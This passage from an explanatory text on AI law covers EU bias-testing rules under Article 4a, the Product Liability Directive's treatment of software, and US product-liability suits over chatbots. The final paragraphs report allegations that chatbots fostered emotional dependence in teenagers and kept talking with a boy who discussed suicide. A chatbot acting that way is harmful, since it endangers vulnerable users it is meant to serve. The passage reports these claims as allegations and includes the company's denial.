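These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people have to rely mainly on the EU's older laws on discrimination and data protection.

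The same amendment added Article 4a, which deals with a practical obstacle to testing. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. A developer that obeys this rule may be unable to tell whether its system treats ethnic groups differently. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, and Article 4a extends the possibility to deployers and to other kinds of AI. The conditions are strict:

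- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The organisation protects the data, limits who can see them and does not pass them to others.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.
- It records why it needed them.

Measured ethnicity is much better evidence than a guess from surnames and addresses. However, Article 4a only permits organisations to use sensitive data they can obtain, and people who distrust an agency may refuse to disclose their ethnicity. The article also does not permit the agency to use ethnicity when deciding individual cases.

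### Liability for injuries

Discrimination law does little for a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, unless the fault affects some groups more than others. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers such injuries, because it treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules continue to govern earlier ones. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law.

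Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant shows that this is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

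The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone does not create liability. A patient with dark skin could therefore claim if a program missed their cancer, but a person denied a job interview because of a biased model could not. This matches the distinction between non-maleficence and fairness quite closely, although losing a job can do more damage than many of the injuries the directive covers.

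In the United States, families have used product liability law to sue the makers of chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbot characters. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument that early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

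Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and that it did not end conversations in which Adam discussed killing himself. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help.

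In many states, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a feasible alternative design would have reduced the risk at reasonable cost. This argument resembles the third step of the disparate impact test. Like due care, it requires a developer to look for a safer version before release. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that ends certain conversations or alerts a parent. In a suicide case, causation is harder to prove than the defect, because a suicide usually has several causes.
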